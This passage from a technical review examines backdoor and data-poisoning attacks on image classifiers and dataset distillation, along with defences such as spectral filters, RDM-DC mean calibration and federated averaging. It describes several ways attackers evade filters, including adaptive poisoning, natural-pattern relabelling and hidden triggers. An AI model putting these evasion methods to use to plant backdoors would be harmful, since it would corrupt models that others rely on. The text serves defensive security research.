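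Better features don't improve every filter. Inside the target class of the dog-to-cat attack, activation clustering had an AUROC of 0.903 on the poisoned network's features and 0.122 on DINOv2's. The method looks for a group that responds to the trigger, and a network that never learned the trigger produces no such group. But a check that compares images with their labels will probably miss a clean-label poison, because its label is correct. To cover both cases, a distiller would need features from both the poisoned network and one that never learned the trigger.

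An attacker who knows about the new filter can evade it. Dey and Islam gave an attacker the defender's scoring code and let it choose flips with low suspicion scores. The class-average filter then caught 1.4% of the flips, while the cruder neighbour count caught 58.5% of the same flips. In a later experiment, auditing with a test the attacker hadn't targeted didn't help the final model. But restricting the choice of flips also weakened the attack. Attack success rates in that experiment were between 14% and 24% after filtering and only four or five points higher without it, compared with 94.7% for the unrestricted attack.

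### Patterns already in the photographs

An attacker can also do without an artificial trigger. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe one such method, Discover-and-Relabel (DAR), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*. The attacker searches clean images for a pattern that many of them nearly share, such as similar pixels in the bottom-right corner or similar low-frequency content (the broad distribution of light and colour), and relabels the images that have it as the target class. At test time, the attacker copies the pattern into any image.

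On ImageNet, relabelling 3% of the whole dataset gave the low-frequency version an attack success rate of 100%. A spectral-signature detector didn't reduce this, but it cut the rate for an ordinary blended trigger to 15.7%. With only 1% relabelled, the low-frequency version still reached 99.7%, compared with 70.2% for the corner-pixel version.

The main experiment tests knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns from a teacher's outputs on clean images. Many researchers had seen this as a way to remove backdoors, as some now see dataset distillation. With four conventional attacks, the teacher's ASR was at least 97.7%, but the student's was below 1%. With DAR, the student's ASR was above 96%, because ordinary photographs contain the pattern and the student learns the false rule from the teacher's outputs on them. The backdoor disappeared when Lee and colleagues removed the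 target class from the student's images.

These results don't apply directly to dataset distillation, where the student trains on synthetic images. Decoupled methods are the closest to the setup tested, because a network trained on the real data supplies soft labels for the synthetic images. If the distilled images keep the broad light and colour of the originals, those labels might pass the rule to the student, but this is untested here.

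If DAR were used against an honest distiller, counting the images in each class would expose it. ImageNet-1K has a little over a thousand images per class, so giving 3% of the dataset a single label adds more than 30,000 images to one class. But in the setting that Lee and colleagues studied, the attacker trains the teacher and nobody else sees the data.

### Limits that no filter avoids

A published filter with a fixed rule gives the attacker a precise target. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, write the filter's rule directly into the attack:

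$$\max_{\mathcal{D}_p}\;L(\hat\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{test}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\mathcal{D}_p|=\varepsilon|\mathcal{D}_c|,\quad s_\beta(x,y)<\tau_y\ \text{ for every poisoned point}$$

The attacker adds a set of poisoned points $\mathcal{D}_p$, whose size is a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean data $\mathcal{D}_c$, to make the trained model $\hat\theta$ as inaccurate as possible on test data. The filter gives each point a score $s_\beta$ for how unusual it looks and removes points in class $y$ that score above the cut-off $\tau_y$. The attacker chooses only poisoned points that score no higher than the cut-off for their class, so the filter removes none of them.

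Attackers can evade filters more easily by coordinating their poisoned points. A filter that discards points far from their neighbours will keep a poisoned point if other poisoned points surround it, however far the group lies from the clean data. Koh and colleagues tested five common filters, based on distances to class centres, training loss, nearest neighbours and similar measures. With 3% poison, their attacks raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. Older attacks designed without the filters in mind all failed.

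These attacks targeted linear classifiers and aimed to reduce overall accuracy rather than plant a backdoor, and the attacker knew the clean data, the test data and the training procedure. The results are therefore weak evidence about image backdoors. The warning about testing still applies, because a filter that stops attackers who ignore it may do nothing against one who designs around it.

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, without assumptions about the data, a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet cats without changing the labels. The trained network was then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. A dataset may contain hats on cats for innocent reasons, and a filter that sees only the images can't tell whether an attacker put them there. An attacker may not even need to alter the data, because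 adding a tennis ball to a photograph makes an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball". Deer antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10 classifiers.

These examples show that the task is badly defined without further assumptions, but they don't show that every filter fails against every attack. A distiller might be happy to remove the hats whoever put them there, since a classifier that mistakes hats for cats is faulty anyway. The tennis balls are harder to deal with, because deleting them would delete the class.

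Certified defences limit the effect of poisoned images without having to identify them. They split the training set into parts, train one network on each part and take a vote among the networks. Each poisoned image lies in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning class leads the runner-up by $\Delta$ votes, an attacker needs at least $\Delta/2$ poisoned images to change the answer, whatever trigger or labels they choose.

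The guarantee is strong but covers only a small number of poisoned images. To certify a prediction against 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images (1% of the training set), a defender would need at least 1,001 networks that all agree, each trained on about 50 images. Against ten poisoned images (0.02%), 21 unanimous networks would be enough, each trained on about 2,400 images. Khaddaj and colleagues report that such methods lose a lot of accuracy and can certify only a very small number of backdoored examples.

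In principle, the guarantee could still hold after distillation, because it requires only that each network dep
on a single part of the data. A distiller could distil each part separately, and the recipient could train one network on each result. But the recipient would then receive 21 or 1,001 distilled datasets, which would lose much of the benefit of compression.

### Choosing a cut-off without knowing the poison

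A wrong guess about the amount of poison can lower accuracy even when the data is clean. In tests by Qi and colleagues, spectral signatures deleted 15% of the images in unpoisoned CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.9%.

A filtering rule that works on one attack can do much worse on another. Dey and Islam deleted every image whose label differed from those of more than half its neighbours. This caught 91.3% of the poison in the truck-to-deer attack but only 67.7% in the dog-to-cat attack. A rule based on the shape of the score distribution caught 95.7% in the dog-to-cat attack, but it deleted 5,917 images, compared with 2,728 under the simple rule. A thousand trusted images also helped the defender set the cut-off. This caught 81.9% of the poison at a false positive rate of 5%, but only 38.8% at 2%.

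SPECTRE also catches less poison when the defender ranks images across all classes, because its scores are comparable only within a class. When Dey and Islam deleted the 2,728 highest-scoring images across all classes in the dog-to-cat attack, they removed 23.3% of the poison. Deleting the same number from the target class alone removed 80.5%.

Rarity alone did not defeat SPECTRE in tests by Qi and colleagues, although a handful of poisoned images can hardly form a cluster and so should be harder to find. With only 50 images carrying an ordinary blended trigger, SPECTRE still removed 84% of them, and the attack success rate fell from 69.7% to 8.7%.

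### Why rankings of filters disagree

In the table for Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, SPECTRE beat spectral signatures on every attack except the adaptive ones. It also did better in Hayase and colleagues' own tests. In the experiments by Khaddaj and colleagues, spectral signatures did better in all six set-ups where both methods have results. Neither comparison is neutral. Mądry, a co-author of the Khaddaj paper, helped to invent spectral signatures, and the team wrote its own version of spectral signatures but used the public code for SPECTRE. The attacks, networks and amounts of poison also differed. SPECTRE's detection rate depends heavily on where the deletions fall, so an implementation detail could explain much of the disagreement.

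Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) propose no defence of their own in *SoK*, which makes their view more independent. They surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defences and five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. The defences' performance varied substantially with the set-up, and good results on easy datasets did not carry over to realistic ones. Selected defences did much worse than originally claimed on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks.

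The survey also helps explain why such failures had gone unnoticed. Researchers had tested over 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% on ImageNet-1K. They rarely tested against clean-label attacks and almost never against an attacker who knew the defence. Fewer than 5% of the defences act before training, as a distiller's filter does, so even this large literature contains few direct tests of the distiller's position.

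### How much poison is safe to leave?

The number of poisoned images that can safely remain after filtering depends on the attack. The table shows how many of 150 poisoned CIFAR-10 images remained after Qi and colleagues applied spectral signatures. The counts are calculated from their average removal rates over three runs.

| Attack | Poisoned images left | ASR before filtering | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
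| Fixed patch | 3 | 99.9% | 1.3% |
| Clean-label | 8 | 93.6% | 40.8% |
| Different trigger for each image (Dynamic) | 18 | 97.5% | 72.4% |
| Different, nearly invisible trigger for each image (ISSBA) | 55 | 95.3% | 1.1% |
| Trigger that works on one source class | 56 | 96.5% | 96.4% |
| Ordinary blend | 69 | 89.0% | 58.6% |

With about 55 images left, one attack stopped working but another remained just as effective. Eight clean-label images were apparently enough for an average success rate of 40.8%, although a single bad run could account for much of it.

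Some attacks also need few poisoned examples to begin with. Fifty blended images, or 0.1% of CIFAR-10, gave an ASR of 69.7%. Khaddaj and colleagues cite work in which about 100 poisoned examples were enough to attack models trained on web-scale datasets, where even a filter with a 99.9% detection rate could overlook a few scattered files. In the experiments described above, the two label-only attacks, FLIP and DAR, used far more, 1% to 5% of the whole dataset. An attacker who can't alter the images seems to need more poisoned examples, which gives a filter more to find.

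Catching more poison doesn't always produce a safer model. In one of Dey and Islam's experiments with an attacker who knew the filter, one test caught 45.0% of the false labels and another caught 28.4%, yet the retrained models' attack success rates differed by only about two percentage points, within the variation between runs. Dey and Islam conclude that the benefit of deletion levels off. However, the attack in that experiment was already weak, so there was little room for improvement, and the pattern may not hold for stronger attacks.

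On the dog-to-cat attack, Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, had a slightly higher AUROC than the class-average filter (0.959 against 0.951). With the same number of deletions, however, the ASR was 67.3% after Confident Learning and 25.7% after the class-average filter. AUROC averages over the entire ranking, while a defender deletes only the images at the top. A distiller who chose between filters by AUROC could pick the worse one, and would find out only after distilling the filtered data and testing a model trained on the result.

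## Can the distillation algorithm be made to ignore poisoned examples?

A distiller can also leave the poisoned images in the data and change the distillation algorithm so that they have less influence on the result. Zheng and Li (2023) did this for distribution matching in *RDM-DC*. In their tests, the change stopped every attack and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. But none of those attacks used a trigger, and the defender knew the poisoning rate, so the results are only indirect evidence that the method works against backdoors.

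RDM-DC (robust distribution matching for dataset condensation) assumes an honest distiller. Zheng and Li suggest that a trusted body, such as a hospital or a government agency, could collect data from many users, distil it with RDM-DC and share the synthetic images.

### How poison shifts the average

Poisoned images contribute to the average features that distribution matching copies. Zheng and Li split this average into two parts, $z=z_D+z_B$, where $z_D$ comes from the clean data and $z_B$ from the poisoned data. They call $z_B$ the poisoned deviation. For a class of $n$ images with a poisoned subset $B$, it is

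$$z_B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x\in B}\psi_\theta(x)$$

where $\psi_\theta$ is again the random network that computes the features. The length of $z_B$ is of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of poison and $d$ the number of features.

By this definition, a poisoned image adds to the deviation even if its features match those of a clean image exactly. The harm depends on how far the poison moves the average. Let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_B$ be the average features of the clean and poisoned images, and $\mu_P$ the average of the mixture. Since $\mu_P=(1-\varepsilon)\mu_D+\varepsilon\mu_B$,

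$$\mu_P-\mu_D=\varepsilon\,(\mu_B-\mu_D)$$

The synthetic images reproduce this shift, which grows with both the share of poisoned images and their distance from the clean ones. Zheng and Li use the name "poisoned deviation" for this shift too.

A small shift can still matter. In Zheng and Li's experiments, attacks meant to lower overall accuracy had no effect at a poisoning rate of 1%, but the same rate was enough for a targeted attack to change a model's prediction for one image the attacker had chosen.

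### Mean calibration

RDM-DC corrects the average before the synthetic images copy it. Each iteration of the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw a network with random parameters.
2. For each class, take a batch of $N$ real images (256 in the experiments), augment them and compute their features $r_i$.
3. Compute the mean $\bar r$ and the covariance of the batch.
4. Find the top eigenvector $v$ of the covariance, which is the direction in which the batch varies most.
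5. Score each image by $|\langle r_i-\bar r,\,v\rangle|$, its distance from the mean along that direction.
6. Drop the $3\varepsilon N$ images with the highest scores.
7. Recompute the mean from the remaining images, and adjust the synthetic images to match it.

Finding the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix exactly would take too much computation, so Zheng and Li approximate it with the power method. The method starts with a random vector, then repeatedly multiplies it by the matrix and rescales it. After a few rounds, the vector points roughly in the same direction as the top eigenvector.

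RDM-DC's score ranks images in the same order as spectral signatures does, but RDM-DC scores a new batch in a new random network in each of 20,000 iterations, so the distiller doesn't need to train a network on poisoned data first. An image dropped in one iteration can return in a later one.

However, poisoned images may not stand out in a random network. They apparently did in Zheng and Li's tests, where the attacker heavily changed pixels across the whole image, but images with a small patch might not. The direction of greatest variation might then reflect something ordinary, such as brightness, and the algorithm would drop the brightest and darkest images.

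### What the lemma guarantees

Zheng and Li prove that the calibration works when the clean and poisoned images are far enough apart. Let $\sigma^2$ be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The condition is

$$\|\mu_D-\mu_B\|^2\;\ge\;\frac{\alpha\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},\qquad \alpha>\frac{2665}{576}\approx 4.63$$

A suitable cut-off along $v$ then reduces the poisoned deviation from order $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ to order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. The means must be about $6.8\sigma$ apart if 10% of a class is poison, and about $21.5\sigma$ apart if 1% is. This condition is slightly easier to meet than the spectral signatures condition that inspired it.

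The proof by Zheng and Li has two main steps. It first shows that when the means are this far apart, the top direction $v$ must point largely along the line between them. It then sets the cut-off at

$$t=\varepsilon\,|\langle\mu_B-\mu_D,\,v\rangle|+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$$

and applies Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie far from its mean. At most a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean images falls beyond the cut-off, and at most a share $4\varepsilon$ of the poisoned images falls within it.

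These limits are loose when the poison is concentrated in one class. Up to 40% of the poisoned images could survive at 10% poison, the largest share the proof covers, and up to 4% could survive at 1% poison. One of the proof's last lines has an extra factor of $\varepsilon$, but the corrected bound is still of order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$.

The lemma's cut-off $t$ depends on averages that the defender doesn't know, so the algorithm drops a fixed share of each batch instead. Zheng and Li expect about $2\varepsilon$ of the images to lie beyond the cut-off, half of them poisoned and half clean, and they set the share at $3\varepsilon$ to leave a margin. The lemma also assumes that the exact mean and covariance are known, while the algorithm estimates both from 256 images.

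### Can poison that lies closer still do harm?

The guarantee does not cover poisoned images whose average lies closer to the clean one. Zheng and Li reply that an attack with such images will not succeed, because the shift is then less than

$$\varepsilon\,\|\mu_D-\mu_B\|<\sigma\sqrt{\alpha\varepsilon}$$

They add that distribution matching was not vulnerable in practice when the attacker could change the pixels only slightly, but they give no figures for this.

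The inequality is correct, but it does not prove that the attack fails. An attacker who poisons 10% of a class could shift its average by up to $0.68\sigma$ without meeting the lemma's condition. Because $\sigma$ must cover the direction where the images vary most, a shift of that size could be large in a direction where they vary little. The argument also does not establish how large a shift an attack needs.

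Experiments with triggers give mixed support for the claim that a small shift is harmless. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the fixed patch of NaiveAttack had an attack success rate (ASR) of at most 0.113 under distribution matching on five datasets, which fits the claim. But their SneakDoor attack, designed to keep poisoned images close to the target class in feature space, reached 0.881 on STL10 with poisoned images equal to 10% of the clean target class. Their InkDrop attack, which also pulls poisoned features towards the target class, reached 0.997 on CIFAR-10.

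Neither attack settles the question, because both rely on closeness as measured by a trained network, whereas RDM-DC measures distance with randomly initialised ones. Some of the attacks' success may also come from faint patterns that would fool a clean model too. Yang and colleagues cite RDM-DC but did not include it among the defences they tested against SneakDoor.

### The defender must know the poisoning rate

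The calibration handles one class at a time, so $\varepsilon$ must be the fraction of that class that is poisoned, which can be much higher than the rate for the whole dataset. One per cent of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, and if they all lie in one class of 5,000, that class is 10% poisoned. Zheng and Li point out that the defender must then use the higher figure.

A batch of 256 images from the poisoned class then contains about 26 poisoned ones. The table shows what the rule does to such a batch in the best possible case, where the scores rank every poisoned image above every clean one.

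| Poisoning rate the defender enters | Images dropped | Poisoned images left | Clean images lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 or 8 | 18 or 19 | 0 |
| 5% | 38 | 0 | 12 |
| 10% (correct) | 77 | 0 | 51 |
| 20% | 154 | 0 | 128 |

A defender who enters the poisoning rate for the whole dataset leaves most of the poison in place, however good the scores are. Entering too high a rate discards clean images needlessly, and even the correct rate discards about 22% of the clean images in the batch.

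The defender usually doesn't know which class is the target either. To be safe, they would have to enter 10% for all ten classes and drop 30% of every batch, including batches from the nine clean classes. Ordinary images might return in later iterations, but images that look unusual to most random networks would rarely count towards the average. This could make the synthetic images less varied, as filtering could.

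The rule fails once a third of a class is poisoned, because $3\varepsilon$ then equals one and the algorithm drops the entire batch. SneakDoor's main results on STL10 come from such a mixture, with one poisoned image for every two clean ones. A filter such as SPECTRE could help estimate the poisoning rate beforehand, but the distiller would then have to train a network on the suspect data, which RDM-DC otherwise avoids.

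### Tests on single target images

Zheng and Li tested attacks that target a single image. For example, an attacker might try to make the final model classify a particular photograph of a truck as an airplane. The attack uses no trigger, and the model should behave normally on every other truck. The attack success rate here is the share of runs in which the model gives the chosen image the attacker's label, so each run scores either 0% or 100%.

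They used three attacks:

- The gradient-matching attack, which Geiping and colleagues designed for ordinary training, alters real airplane images until their combined gradient resembles the one that the truck would produce if its label were "airplane". The attacker needs several pre-trained networks, and Zheng and Li used 16.
- Distribution-matching poisoning, their own attack, alters the airplane images until their average features resemble those of the truck across many random networks. It doesn't need pre-trained networks.
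- The direct attack puts the truck itself into the training data with the label "airplane".

In the first two attacks, the poisoned images have correct labels, and the attacker can change each pixel value by up to 64 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacker poisoned 1% of the whole dataset, and the distilled datasets had 50 images per class. The table compares ordinary distribution matching with RDM-DC.

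| Attack and dataset | ASR, ordinary | ASR, RDM-DC | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, RDM-DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, CIFAR-10 | 20% | 0% | 59.59% | 57.78% |
| Distribution-matching poisoning, CIFAR-10 | 60% | 0% | 59.25% | 57.65% |
| Direct attack, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0% | 59.29% | 57.79% |
| Distribution-matching poisoning, Tiny-ImageNet | 100% | 0% | 18.49% | 17.68% |

The CIFAR-10 figures come from 25 runs, five for each of five target images, so the 60% is 15 runs. Five targets is a small sample. An attack that worked on 45% of all possible targets would fail on all five about one time in twenty. When Zheng and Li allowed pixel changes of up to 128, distribution-matching poisoning succeeded in every run against ordinary distillation, but they report no result for RDM-DC at that strength.

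Changes of up to 64 levels can be visible. Zheng and Li argue that such changes are realistic, since an inspector who checks 50 random images from a dataset with 1% poison has a 60% chance of seeing none of it. But the first two attacks put all their poison in one class. An inspector who checked 50 images from each of the ten classes, 500 in all, would have only a 0.5% chance of missing it. A large distiller could easily do that for ten classes, though not for thousands.

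### Why simpler robust averages did worse

Statisticians have several standard averages that a few bad values cannot distort much. The median takes the middle value of each feature separately. The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values of each feature, then averages the rest. The truncated mean drops whole images, those farthest from the average. Zheng and Li tried all three against distribution-matching poisoning on CIFAR-10.

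| Average that the synthetic images copy | Clean test accuracy (CTA) | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 59.25% | 60% |
| Median | 44.08% | 60% |
| Trimmed mean | 51.14% | 60% |
| Truncated mean | 57.04% | 44% |
| Mean calibration (RDM-DC) | 57.65% | 0% |

Using the median or the trimmed mean reduced accuracy a lot without lowering the attack success rate. Zheng and Li suspect that both discard too much information, because they treat each feature separately and never keep all the features of any one image together.

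The truncated mean keeps whole images, but it measures distance across all directions at once, which can hide the poison. Suppose there are 2,000 features, each with a standard deviation of one. A typical clean image then lies about 44.7 units from the average, and a poisoned image displaced by a further seven units in one direction lies only about 45.3 units away. The displacement would be obvious if measured along that direction alone, where it is seven standard deviations.

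The comparison may not be quite fair to the simpler methods. Zheng and Li also set the number of dropped values to $3\varepsilon N$ for these, but do not make clear whether $\varepsilon$ was the 1% rate for the dataset or the 10% rate for the class. If it was 1%, the truncated mean could remove at most eight of the roughly 26 poisoned images in a batch.

### Would the method stop a trigger?

RDM-DC may be particularly well suited to the attacks in these tests. Distribution-matching poisoning moves all 500 images towards the features of the same picture, so they share a direction, which is what RDM-DC looks for. The direct attack may be even easier to detect, because if it fills its share of the data with copies of one photograph, those copies will have identical features.

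In an ordinary trigger backdoor, the poisoned images come from many classes and share only the trigger and the wrong label. A strong whole-image overlay should move their features in a common direction even in a random network, so RDM-DC might well catch it. A two-by-two patch should move them much less. Failing to catch such a patch would often be harmless, because distribution matching also tends to lose a fixed patch, but DoorPing's optimised patch survived distribution matching on CIFAR-10. These predictions about RDM-DC are based on how it works, and Zheng and Li's experiments do not test them.

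An attacker who knew about the calibration could also spread the poison over several directions, for example by using several triggers. The algorithm removes images along only one direction per batch, so some triggers might remain. Random networks would change the top direction between iterations, which could limit this evasion, but the paper doesn't test this either.

### Starting from noise or from real images

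Distillation can start from synthetic images filled with random noise or from copies of real photographs. Zheng and Li used noise. They warn that all the methods they compared become very vulnerable if the starting photographs include poisoned ones, but they give no figures.

This is probably because distribution matching controls only the average of the synthetic images. If one of 50 starting images carries a trigger, it contributes 2% of that average, and small changes to the other 49 can offset it. The algorithm can therefore match the average without erasing the trigger. Calibrating the real average doesn't help, because the poison is already in the synthetic set.

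If 10% of a class is poisoned and a distiller draws 50 starting images from it at random, at least one will be poisoned about 99.5% of the time. The chance falls to about 65% with ten images and 10% with one. If only 1% of the class is poisoned, 50 random images will still include at least one poisoned image about 40% of the time.

A distiller who wants to start from real photographs could use trusted ones. A ten-class dataset distilled to 50 images per class would need only 500, which is far fewer than most filters that rely on trusted data need, and few enough for a person to check them all. Starting from random noise instead would also avoid poisoned starting images.

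### Other distillation methods

RDM-DC needs an average that the distiller can correct, so it doesn't transfer easily to every kind of distillation. For gradient matching, Zheng and Li suggest calibrating the gradients instead of the features, but they leave the experiments to future work. The distiller would need a separate gradient for each image in the batch to decide which ones to drop, and these usually take more time or memory to compute than one gradient for the whole batch.

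Trajectory matching and the decoupled methods are harder to adapt because poison can enter earlier, through the networks they train on the real data. A distiller would have to filter the data before training those networks or make their training resistant to backdoors.

Later work on robust distillation has addressed other problems. *Robust Dataset Condensation using Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) builds resistance to wrong labels into the distillation process, so the distiller doesn't need to clean the data beforehand. Its experiments include distilling CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise to ten images per class. Some of the noise is artificial and some comes from real human labelling errors.

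For the reasons given earlier, resistance to label noise is weak evidence of protection from backdoors, even though a 40% noise rate sounds far more demanding than 1% poison.

Researchers also call a distilled dataset "robust" if models trained on it resist small changes to test images or perform well on rare groups. Improving performance on rare groups could conflict with backdoor defence, because a method that gives extra weight to small, unusual groups of training images might also give extra weight to the poisoned ones, which form such a group.

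### Federated distillation

In federated distillation, the server cannot run RDM-DC because it has no access to the raw images, so it has to limit the damage when it merges the clients' contributions.

The scheme by Arazzi and colleagues starts from random images, which avoids poisoned starting photographs. The server merges the clients' versions by taking a plain average. With five clients, accuracy was close to that of central distillation in most tests. On CIFAR-10 at ten images per class, it was 43.65%, compared with 44.29% for central distillation. The largest gap was on the GTSRB traffic signs at 50 images per class, where accuracy was 71.08%, compared with 75.64%.

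Arazzi and colleagues tested the scheme against DoorPing, the attack by Liu and colleagues that re-optimises its trigger during distillation. They used 3, 5 and 10 clients and gave the attacker control of $(z-1)/2$ of $z$ clients, just under half. The attack still worked with three clients, but its success generally fell as the number of clients rose, most clearly on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB with ten clients. The paper gives the success rates only in a chart.

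Arazzi and colleagues conclude that the scheme is robust with enough clients. The attack did weaken as clients were added, even though the attacker's share of them rose from one in three to two in five and then to four or five in ten (the formula gives 4.5). A growing honest majority therefore cannot explain the trend. Perhaps each malicious client optimised its own trigger, and the triggers partly cancelled out in the average. If so, attackers who agreed on one trigger might do much better.

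Plain averaging also lets a single client exaggerate its contribution. If the server averages ten contributions, a client can shift the average by a chosen amount by shifting its own images ten times as far. The server could prevent this by capping how far each contribution may differ from the previous round's images.

It could also replace the average with a median for each pixel. If attackers control fewer than half of the clients, each pixel's median lies within the range of values that honest clients sent. The median hurt accuracy badly in Zheng and Li's tests, but they applied it to the features of very different photographs. Contributions from honest clients with similar data should resemble one another much more, so accuracy might fall less.

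Arazzi and colleagues assume that all clients hold similar data. If the clients are hospitals with different kinds of patients, an honest client's contribution may look as unusual as a malicious client's, and capping contributions or taking their median could remove the rare cases that make federation worthwhile.

The scheme's main security feature is meant to stop the server from reconstructing clients' private images, but it gives the server no way to recognise a client that is planting a backdoor. Each client moves part of a label's probability to other randomly chosen labels before computing its gradients. On CIFAR-10, this raised the error of the reconstructed images from 0.80 to 1.92.

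## Can a backdoor be detected in the finished distilled dataset?

Filtering and robust distillation both need the raw images. Someone who receives a finished distilled dataset may have only a hundred synthetic images to examine, and filters designed for tens of thousands of photographs are unreliable on so few. In published tests, these filters found some backdoors, missed others, and sometimes rated backdoored images as less suspicious than clean ones. The tests are too small to establish how often a recipient could expect each result.

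### Why ten images per class are too few

Most of the filters described earlier estimate what a normal class looks like from the average and covariance of its features. Suppose again that there are 2,000 features, each with a standard deviation of one. The average of 5,000 random images is then about 0.6 units from the true class average, while the average of ten is about 14 units away. The error with ten images is twice the seven-unit shift that the trigger caused in the earlier example, which is the effect the filter has to detect.

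Estimating the covariance is harder still. Ten points can vary in at most nine directions, so the estimate shows no variation in the other 1,991. SPECTRE works in fewer directions, but its robust estimator needs a number of images that grows with the square of the number of directions. Ignoring constants, 5,000 images are enough for about 70 directions and ten for about three.

The filters also treat the images in a class as independent samples from one distribution. This is roughly true of photographs, but a distiller optimises all the synthetic images in a class together, so one image can make up for what another lacks. False alarms are also harmful, because each one deletes a tenth of a class.

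### When every image in the class is suspect

In a poisoned raw dataset, most images in the target class are usually clean, and a filter looks for the minority that differ. Distillation can mix the trigger into every synthetic image of that class, which leaves no clean majority. Liu and colleagues treat all the target-class images in a DoorPing dataset as backdoored. A filter that compares these images only with one another may find nothing unusual, because they all contain the backdoor.

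A defender could compare the class with other classes, as SCAn does, or with clean distilled images of the same class, but a recipient normally doesn't have those images. Ordinary photographs are a poor substitute because clean synthetic images often start as noise and keep textures that no camera would produce. A detector that looks for unnatural pictures would therefore flag clean and backdoored datasets alike.

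Deleting suspect images also makes less sense after distillation. If all ten images in the target class carry the backdoor, a perfect filter would delete the entire class. The recipient would be better off deciding whether to accept or reject the whole dataset.

### Looking at the images

A person can look through a hundred images in a few minutes, but researchers disagree about whether that person would notice a trigger. Liu and colleagues judged DoorPing's trigger unrecognisable, and Chung and colleagues expect triggers to be hard to see because a distilled image has no clear connection to particular originals. Yang and colleagues, however, found visible artefacts from earlier attacks, with examples in the SneakDoor and InkDrop papers.

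Liu, Yang and their colleagues based their opposite judgements on pictures they chose themselves. A better test would be to show inspectors clean and backdoored distilled datasets in random order and count how often they identify the backdoored ones. The inspectors should not have a clean version of the same dataset for comparison, since a recipient wouldn't have one either.

Inspection is most likely to work when the trigger remains a distinct object. A patch stamped on a finished synthetic image is plainly visible, and a patch on a photograph used as a starting image may survive distillation. Averaging all the images in a class pixel by pixel might also help, because this weakens the noise but preserves a patch that appears in the same place in every image. A trigger that changes during distillation, as DoorPing's does, would leave a fainter mark.

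An attacker can also avoid a distinct patch. Liu and colleagues tested a version of DoorPing whose trigger starts as a random test photograph from the target class. In each round of distillation, 500 optimisation steps push the photograph towards black while keeping one neuron of the network strongly active. Liu and colleagues could not recognise the resulting dark overlay by eye. Hiding the trigger weakened the attack, which usually worked better than NaiveAttack but never better than the ordinary DoorPing patch.

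### Filters on DoorPing's distilled images

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct tests of detection in a finished dataset. They applied SCAn, spectral signatures and SPECTRE to datasets distilled with DoorPing at ten images per class, across all sixteen combinations of distillation method, network and image set.

SCAn flags a class as contaminated when its test statistic exceeds 7.389 ($e^2$). The target class's statistic was below this threshold in every case. The highest value was 7.075, for Fashion-MNIST with gradient matching and the ConvNet, and most of the others were below 3.

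These results show that SCAn's standard threshold fails on this data, but the target class might still have stood out from the others. Liu and colleagues report the statistic only for the target class, so readers can't check whether it was the highest of the ten classes. A likelihood-ratio test adds up evidence from individual images, and ten images can provide much less evidence than 5,000. A defender could set a more suitable threshold by distilling some trusted data with the same method and running SCAn on the result.

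The table shows the results of the other two tests. Each cell gives the average spectral score of the backdoored images, then the average score of the clean images, then SPECTRE's accuracy. Spectral signatures should give backdoored images higher scores than clean ones.

| Distillation method and network | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, AlexNet | 7.6 / 9.5, 60% | 7.0 / 10.2, 80% | 5.2 / 5.6, 20% | 6.4 / 11.0, 100% |
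| Original method, ConvNet | 6.8 / 9.1, 90% | 4.8 / 5.7, 50% | 4.5 / 4.1, 40% | 5.1 / 9.4, 100% |
| Gradient matching, AlexNet | 4.6 / 2.2, 60% | 1.1 / 2.4, 70% | 10.0 / 8.7, 50% | 4.2 / 15.9, 50% |
| Gradient matching, ConvNet | 5.4 / 2.9, 50% | 11.0 / 11.7, 40% | 2.6 / 4.1, 50% | 23.0 / 10.8, 70% |

The backdoored images had the lower spectral score in 11 of the 16 combinations, including seven of the eight that used the original method. This may be because images optimised to carry the same trigger resemble one another more than clean images do. If so, an unusually low score might be a warning sign. But with gradient matching, the backdoored images scored lower in four cases and higher in the other four, so a defender would not know whether to look for low or high scores.

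To test SPECTRE, Liu and colleagues mixed equal numbers of backdoored and clean distilled images in the target class, so random guessing would be right half the time. SPECTRE's accuracy averaged 61% across the two distillation methods. With the original method, it reached at least 80% in four of eight cases. Picking ten of twenty images at random would reach at least 80% only about once in 87 attempts, so these four results are unlikely to be luck. With gradient matching, SPECTRE never exceeded 70% and averaged 55%, close to guessing.

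The 20% result on STL10 is also unlikely to be due to chance. SPECTRE seems to have separated the two groups fairly well but flagged the wrong one. Its robust estimates assume that most of the data are clean, which is not true of an even mixture.

This test also gave the defender two advantages that a recipient would rarely have, knowledge of the target class and clean distilled images to mix into it. Liu and colleagues conclude that SPECTRE is unreliable against DoorPing, and their results support this. However, SPECTRE detected the backdoored SVHN images perfectly with the original method, so distilled images can contain a trace that a feature-based filter can find.

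### Deleting images and retraining

Chung and colleagues tested whether filters could remove a backdoor from the distilled dataset. They applied four cleaning methods, including SCAn, activation clustering and spectral signatures, to distilled images poisoned with simple-trigger or relax-trigger, then trained a ResNet on the images that remained.

The fourth was a modified version of STRIP, a run-time filter that blends other pictures into an image and checks whether the model's prediction changes. The prediction for an ordinary image soon changes, but a strong trigger can keep the model predicting the target class. The modified version uses this test to remove suspicious training images.

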